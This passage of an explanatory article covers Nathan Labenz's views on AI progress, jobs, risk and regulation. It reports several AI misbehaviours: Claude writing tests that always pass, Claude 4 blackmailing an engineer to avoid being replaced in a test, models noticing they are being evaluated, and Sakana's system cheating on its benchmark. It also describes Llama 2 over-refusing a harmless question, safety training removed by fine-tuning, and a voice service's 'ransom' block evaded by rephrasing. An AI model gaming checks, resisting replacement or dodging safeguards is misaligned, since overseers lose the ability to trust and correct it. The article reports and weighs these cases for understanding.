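Some of Labenz's evidence counted directly against a stall and didn't depend on anyone's impressions. METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks would take a person. GPT-5 had reached about two hours, the longest of any model at the time and above the existing trend line.

Labenz also said the leading developers reported a clear path to at least two more years of similar progress. The developers had a commercial interest in saying so, which makes METR's measurements stronger evidence for his case.

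### Mathematics and scientific discovery

Labenz thought Newport had badly underrated reasoning models. GPT-4 had struggled with high-school mathematics, but in 2025 models from several companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. On FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, the best score had risen from about 2 to about 25 per cent in roughly a year.

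He admitted that the same models still had odd weaknesses. He liked to show them a photograph of a tic-tac-toe board on which one player had made a mistake, and ask whether the other player could force a win. Most models gave the answer that the game always ends in a draw with good play, and only the newest sometimes got it right.

For scientific discovery, Labenz's main example was Google's AI co-scientist. Google's team had divided the scientific method into steps, such as proposing hypotheses, reviewing the literature and designing experiments, and had written instructions for a model to carry out each one. After what Labenz thought was several days' work, the system proposed the correct answer to a virology problem that had puzzled scientists for years. Labenz explained that a group of virologists had already confirmed the answer in the laboratory but hadn't yet published it, yet he went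 on to say that nobody had known it before. The system's result was impressive, but it did not extend human knowledge.

He also described new antibiotics that a group at MIT had developed using specialised biology models. The drugs attacked resistant bacteria in a new way but still had to be tested. In 2024 Labenz had excluded such narrow systems when he said that AI had made few discoveries, so the antibiotics didn't meet his own standard. A Stanford project came closer, with language-model agents that debated ideas with one another, used specialised protein software and designed possible treatments for new strains of COVID.

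Labenz said discoveries were still hard to get from GPT-5 and its rivals but were "starting to happen sometimes". He expected AI's important contributions to science to be clear to everyone by 2027 or 2028.

### Agents, deception and goals

In January 2024 Labenz correctly predicted that image-reading models would make web agents much more capable, because people design websites to be looked at. Feeding a page's code to GPT-4 Turbo could cost more than a dollar per mouse click, while a screenshot cost about a twelfth of a cent. In October 2025 he listed general computer use among the advances since GPT-4.

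He also used METR's measure to project future progress. If the task length doubled every four months, the faster of two rates he mentioned, it would grow from two hours to about two working days in a year, and to two weeks or more after another year. He called this rate a little aggressive. At the slower rate, doubling every seven months, the task length would reach only about three working days after two years.

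Torenberg raised another METR study that seemed to suggest the opposite. Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Labenz accepted the result but thought the study tested AI in the conditions where it helped least. The programmers knew their large, mature projects very well, the models dated from early 2025, and many participants were new to the coding tool.

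These are good reasons not to generalise from the study. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, which casts doubt on Labenz's evidence from personal experience. He had told Wiblin in 2023 that GPT-4 made him about three times faster at creating software, but he gave no measurement.

As agents improved, Labenz saw more bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its reward without doing what people want. Claude, for example, sometimes wrote software tests that passed whether or not the program worked. Such a test would mislead a user who trusted it, so this comes close to the deception he had wanted people to watch for, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. He expected new kinds of misbehaviour to keep appearing as tasks grew longer, and thought developers would reduce each kind without eliminating it.

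Claude 4 went further in a test by Anthropic that Labenz described on the a16z podcast. The researchers gave the model access to an engineer's email and told it that a less ethical version would replace it. Claude found evidence that the engineer was having an affair and tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced. In another test, it came across illegal conduct and emailed the FBI.

The blackmail is a hint that a model might have goals of its own. But the researchers had designed that scenario to see what Claude would do, and a consistent motive would have to show up across many different situations. Labenz thought people were too quick to dismiss such results as staged. About a billion people were already using AI and connecting it to their email. He suggested that even a one-in-10,000 chance of serious misbehaviour might frighten people away from giving agents long tasks.

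Models became better at recognising their own situation. Labenz noted in 2025 that their reasoning increasingly included remarks that they seemed to be in a test, and warned that this made test results harder to trust. By his account, Anthropic had reported that Claude 4 gamed its rewards about two-thirds less than before. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

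### Jobs

Labenz expected AI to reduce employment most where demand for the work is limited. His main example was customer service. The software company Intercom's AI agent resolved about 65 per cent of requests, up from about 55 per cent a few months earlier. If such a system reached 90 per cent, a company would need ten times as many requests to keep all its staff busy, and he couldn't imagine customers sending that many. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because the requests left for people are likely to be harder and take longer.

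He thought software was different because companies might want ten or even a hundred times as much of it, which could protect programmers' jobs for a while. But when Torenberg asked about the next five years, Labenz predicted fewer engineers. He thought the best engineers would remain hard to replace, but in many cases he would already choose AI models over a junior engineer.

Labenz also said that if AI stopped improving, people could still automate 50 to 80 per cent of work within five to ten years. Someone would first have to sit with workers in each job and record the practical knowledge they had never written down. AI did not stop improving, so nobody can test this estimate directly, but it helps explain the slow adoption he had noticed in January 2025. He thought managers' lack of will was often a bigger obstacle than the limits of the technology.

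Employment figures so far support the direction of Labenz's forecast for customer service more than its scale. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but they may not have caused it. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Philippine call centres and business service firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. Labenz said the effects on employment would be undeniable by 2027 or 2028, so his deadline has not yet passed.

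He had also described an AI system that outperformed the people who checked documents for an American state government, and asked where those workers would go. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

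## How dangerous he thought AI was, and what he wanted done

Labenz wanted people to make much more use of the AI they already had, and he wanted developers to wait before building anything much stronger. On 80,000 Hours in December 2023, he called himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". He held both positions because he thought AI's benefits arrived at a lower level of capability than its worst dangers. He thought GPT-4 was in a "sweet spot", able to help people with programming, medical questions and legal problems but too weak to cause a catastrophe. He didn't expect this to last, and said that by GPT-5 "basically all bets are off".

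### Why he wanted to wait

Labenz's main argument was that AI's capabilities were improving faster than developers' control over them. GPT-4 could write code at close to human level and, with the right tools, operate a chemistry laboratory. Its safety training was patchy, and he found it hard to make the model say anything racist but easy to get its help with less obvious harms, such as making dangerous chemicals. He told 80,000 Hours in the January 2024 episode that misbehaviour in current models worried him mainly as an early warning about later ones. If developers couldn't control GPT-4, he saw little reason to trust them with a far more capable system.

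He acknowledged that the trend might reverse. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train, and the next steps might cost $1 billion or $10 billion, which could slow progress. OpenAI's safety researchers might also produce good results. Until one of these things happened, he didn't think it was prudent to build a system that outperformed people at everything.

He also argued that safe behaviour doesn't come by default. His months with GPT-4-early had convinced him of this, and he saw a precedent in human history. People had driven their closest relatives and most large animals outside Africa to extinction, largely without thinking about it. The comparison shows that a capable species can destroy others without malice. It is a weaker guide to AI, because developers can choose what to train a model to do, while nobody trained early humans to protect other species. Labenz thought that making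 AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy or impossibly hard, but that somebody had to do the work.

He described a more specific mechanism in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show*, recorded in 2024. The people who rate answers during RLHF make mistakes and have biases, so the true answer and the highest-scoring answer sometimes differ. A model that learns to tell the two apart can score higher by telling raters what they want to hear, which gives it an incentive to deceive them. Labenz also raised instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. An AI might therefore resist being turned off or seek power whatever its goal was.

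Labenz didn't think any particular disaster was likely. He told Halaris there were so many ways for the future to become strange and dangerous that together they added up to a serious risk. This is a fair answer to critics who pick one scenario and call it far-fetched, but it makes his position hard to test, because a long list of unlikely scenarios doesn't show how large the combined risk is.

### Self-driving cars

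He wanted to speed up self-driving cars more than any other technology. In the conversation with Torenberg that 80,000 Hours replayed, he read from a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had covered 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel and caused no injury claims. Human drivers, at their rate of 1.11 claims per million miles, would have caused about four. Waymo's cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers.

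Four expected injuries is a small number to judge by, but the study also found fewer claims over 35 million miles of testing with a specialist on board. Labenz said he didn't know how often staff had intervened in the driverless trips.

He had also borrowed a friend's Tesla for an eight-hour trip. The car handled darkness, curves and light rain, but handed control back to him in a thunderstorm and tried to stop on a motorway exit where the signs were confusing. He wanted cities to help by fixing such signs and trimming the trees that hid them.

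Labenz had two reasons for treating self-driving cars differently from general AI. Human drivers kill many people, so a safer replacement saves lives even if it sometimes crashes. A self-driving car also has only one job, so nobody needs to worry that it will do science or try to control anything else. He wanted more powerful AI to have the same limitation.

### Narrow systems and a delay

Labenz first asked OpenAI to question its goal. The company had recently listed "AGI focus" as its first core value and said that anything that didn't serve AGI was out of scope. Labenz called this ideological, because OpenAI was pursuing general ability for its own sake instead of starting from a problem it wanted to solve. He also noted that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes only what the system can do, so many different systems could meet it. He urged the staff not to settle for the first one they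 could build, comparing this to marrying the first person you date.

He preferred the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of comprehensive AI services, in which developers build many superhuman systems, each specialised in one kind of work. Labenz suggested that OpenAI could offer perhaps 20 separate assistants, such as one for writing and one for code, each with large gaps in what it could do. He thought ten systems that each beat people at one thing would be much less dangerous than one system that beat them at all ten.

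He admitted that this had drawbacks. People liked being able to bring any question to ChatGPT, and training on everything had produced the strongest models. A harder problem is that people can connect narrow systems. Linking one that plans, one that writes code and one that browses the web rebuilds much of the generality that Drexler's plan is meant to avoid.

By 2024 Labenz had a working example of specialised AI. OpenAI had given GPT-4 extra legal training for the startup Harvey, which he guessed took 10 to 20 per cent more computing power. As he remembered it, the result beat ordinary GPT-4 on legal work more than nine times out of ten. He told Halaris that he would rather see $100 billion go into projects like this, in medicine, law and shipping, than into the single $100 billion data centre that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning. The Harvey model is good evidence that developers can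 make AI more useful without a huge increase in scale. It is weaker evidence that specialising AI makes it safer, because the model started from GPT-4 and presumably kept many of its general abilities.

Wiblin agreed that narrow AI could be useful and profitable, but objected that it would only buy time. Chips, data and knowledge would keep spreading. Even if half the world's countries gave up on AGI, others would pursue it because they doubted the danger or feared falling behind. Eventually a rogue group might be able to build it. So people still needed a plan for AGI.

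Labenz largely accepted this, and asked for a delay of at least a couple of years. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the greatest threat of human extinction, followed by engineered pandemics, with everything else far behind. If Ord is right, humanity can wait a few years, because little else is likely to destroy it in the meantime. Wiblin noted that AI might help prevent a pandemic, which complicates the argument.

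### The accelerationists

Labenz called for a pause, but he shared some of the accelerationists' concerns. As he and Wiblin described it on 80,000 Hours, the accelerationist argument is that societies block valuable technology out of fear and rarely consider what they lose. For example, regulators can suspend self-driving cars after one accident and overlook the deaths the cars would have prevented. Labenz regretted that the United States had built so little nuclear power, and agreed that it would be a real shame to lose AI in the same way.

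Some accelerationists also welcome the prospect of AI that surpasses people. Wiblin partly sympathized. He thought future AIs might enjoy experiences humans can't imagine, and that it would be selfish to rule them out forever, but he wanted a few extra years to decide what sort of beings to create. Labenz was open to AI as a worthy successor to humanity, but said GPT-4 felt like an alien and that he wouldn't send it into the universe to represent him.

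He agreed with 80 or 90 per cent of the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, but objected to its list of enemies. He said that if aliens landed, people should find out what the aliens wanted before turning on one another, and he thought AI called for the same approach.

He also objected to the accelerationists' tactics. More than 35 venture capital firms had signed five voluntary commitments on responsible AI, covering such things as testing and "appropriate" transparency. Accelerationists, including people at Andreessen's firm, reacted furiously, and some called for a boycott of the signatories. Labenz found the commitments mild and thought the reaction would make heavy regulation more likely, because politicians would conclude that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself.

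### Regulation and open-weight models

Labenz described himself as a lifelong libertarian and supported limited regulation. He wanted governments to focus on the largest training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any run above 10^26 computing operations, and Labenz guessed that at most ten companies would reach that level in the next year or two. He also approved of the order's much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained on biological sequences. He expected AI to become superhuman at reading DNA sooner than at language, because people had invented language and were already experts in it.

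Large training runs are also hard to hide. Labenz said they needed tens of thousands of chips, each costing about $30,000 and using 700 watts. At those figures, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million and draw 14 megawatts. He feared that stricter rules for ordinary developers would drive them underground, perhaps into networks of home computers that nobody could supervise.

Open-weight models were harder to fit into this approach. Meta had trained its Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests so strictly that it reportedly treated a question about where to buy a Coke as a request for drugs. Researchers then found that they could remove the refusals with further training. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that this took about 100 examples and perhaps a few dollars. Meta's precautions offered little protection once anyone could download the model.

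Meta planned to release a model as strong as GPT-4, and Labenz thought it could still defend doing so. He was much more worried about later models, because he thought enough people would misuse a very powerful system if everyone had unrestricted access. Under a reporting rule, the government would know when Meta was training such a model, but nobody could recall the weights once Meta released them. Labenz also saw the appeal of open models, since Waymark was considering one as a backup in case OpenAI's service failed.

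In 2024 he and a few volunteers also started a project to test products that companies had built with other developers' models, and to report problems privately before publishing them. He described the results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*. Most of the AI phone-calling services he tried let him copy a celebrity's voice and use it for openly criminal calls. When he reported a fake ransom call, one developer blocked the word "ransom", but he got around the block by rephrasing the request. He had more success with a cheap AI filter that caught flagrant crimes and ignored merely offensive speech. These findings support his view that many companies had not tried even simple precautions.

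### China

Labenz rejected the argument that America had to race because China would never slow down. He saw no good reason for the two countries to be enemies, as they were an ocean apart and neither could conquer the other. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb partly by stealing American secrets, and that China might likewise steal powerful AI if the United States raced to build it.

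Wiblin added an argument from game theory. A small number of players can often cooperate if they meet repeatedly and can see what the others are doing, unlike in the often-cited prisoner's dilemma, where two players who can't trust each other both end up worse off. He thought the United States and China roughly met the conditions for cooperation, because few organisations had enough computing power and secrets leaked easily. His argument shows that an agreement is possible, but for one to last, both governments would also have to care more about avoiding disaster than about winning.

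Labenz said he would rather risk China breaking an agreement on autonomous weapons than join a race that guaranteed both sides would have them. In 2024 he criticised the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which he thought gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market. He told Halaris that "the true others are the AIs, not the Chinese". Halaris liked the idea of a global system of governance but doubted that current leaders would create one, and Labenz conceded that he felt he was fighting a losing battle.

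### His reasons for hope in 2024

On Consistently Candid, the host, Sarah Hastings Woodhouse, asked why he wasn't a "hardcore doomer". He put his P(doom), the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, at 10 to 90 per cent, with most of the weight towards the lower end. In the pause debate a year earlier he had said about 10 per cent. He called the new range an expression of "radical uncertainty" and gave eight reasons for not going higher:

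- AI models understood human values surprisingly well.
- Interpretability research was going better than he had expected.
- A lone inventor was unlikely to produce a sudden breakthrough, because progress depended on scale.
- The leaders of the main AI companies had seriously considered the dangers.
- The public was paying attention.
- Governments had responded better than he expected.
- There was a level of AI that was useful without being very dangerous.
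- China's government seemed to recognise some of the risks.

He expected the last of these to fail first. China's leaders were clearly worried about AI's effect on their hold on power, but he didn't know whether they feared losing control of AI itself.

To support the first reason, he described trying to argue Anthropic's Claude 3 into attacking a computer server. He told Claude that Myanmar's military rulers were using the server to persecute people, and that an honest assistant would admit the attack would do more good than harm. Claude conceded that its position might be inconsistent but still refused. Labenz thought Claude was more ethical than the average person.

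Hastings Woodhouse replied that, according to Yudkowsky, the real problem had always been getting AI to care about human values, not understand them. Labenz agreed that it was very unclear what models cared about. His account of RLHF strengthens this objection, since a model that had only learned what people approve of could have given the same answers as Claude. He hoped interpretability research would settle the question, and thought researchers might have a good sense of the answer within a year or two.

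She also challenged the idea of a pause. People could now reproduce GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, for about $20. If training kept getting cheaper, anyone might eventually be able to build a dangerous model, however long the big companies waited. It might then be safer to develop AGI while only a few organisations could do it.

Labenz answered that a pause would still provide useful time. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, far more than an ordinary person could collect and process. He thought the public would need at least a couple of years to catch up with the best companies. This is a reasonable defence of a short pause but not of a long one, and Hastings Woodhouse had asked what would happen if safety turned out to be very difficult.

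By then Labenz had become less strict about when to pause. He thought one more large increase in scale would probably be fine, after which developers should perhaps pause until they could explain with reasonable confidence why their models behaved as they did. This gave the pause a clearer purpose than in the 2023 debate, though he still didn't say how much understanding would be enough.

### Less trust and more alarm in 2025

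Labenz repeated his range of 10 to 90 per cent in spring 2025, talking to Shapira on The Cognitive Revolution's crossover with Doom Debates. He again favoured the lower end, but admitted he didn't really know why, beyond following people like Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

He then divided the risk into two parts. Some of it probably came with developing powerful AI at all. The rest, which he called "really stupid risk", came from superpowers racing to turn AI into a weapon and dominate the world. He thought a race could multiply the basic risk by ten. Shapira said this sounded like what was happening, and Labenz agreed. That is hard to reconcile with his preference for the lower end of the range, because a race that had already begun should have raised his estimate.

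He had also lost a little trust in Amodei. In 2024 he had told Halaris that Anthropic was the most safety-focused of the three leading American developers. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, then built their own models to study them, and had to become a business to pay for the work. But Shapira now said that Amodei had played down an earlier estimate of the danger, and Labenz thought Anthropic had changed its message on several subjects for strategic reasons without properly explaining why. He still thought highly of the company.

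Labenz was also more cautious about interpretability. In his introduction to the episode, he called Anthropic's latest paper outstanding but worried that people were overstating how much it explained and that this could mislead political debates.

Shapira's best challenge was about Labenz's own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He doubted that someone who listened to ten episodes would realise that Labenz thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent. Labenz replied that he tried to be sincere about both the benefits and the dangers, but conceded that he might have grown too used to the risk. By the time he published the conversation, he had decided to mention the stakes in every episode.

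He also expected to sound more alarmed as the evidence grew. His example was an AI system from the company Sakana that was supposed to write faster code for Nvidia's chips. Sakana announced impressive results, then had to apologise because the system had cheated on its test. This struck Labenz because nobody had set up the situation to provoke bad behaviour, and the cheating had fooled a well-funded AI company.

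#### GPT-5 and the danger

Long before GPT-5's release, Labenz had stopped treating it as a likely turning point. In 2024 he told Halaris that GPT-5 probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence even without safeguards, but that he was unsure about GPT-6 or GPT-7. GPT-5's release in August 2025 seems to have barely changed his view of the danger. On the a16z podcast two months later, he still gave roughly the same dates for powerful AI and still expected new kinds of misbehaviour.

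GPT-5 revealed a weakness in his proposal to pause increases in scale. By his own account, its gains had come from post-training, so a pause on much bigger training runs might have let most of that progress continue.
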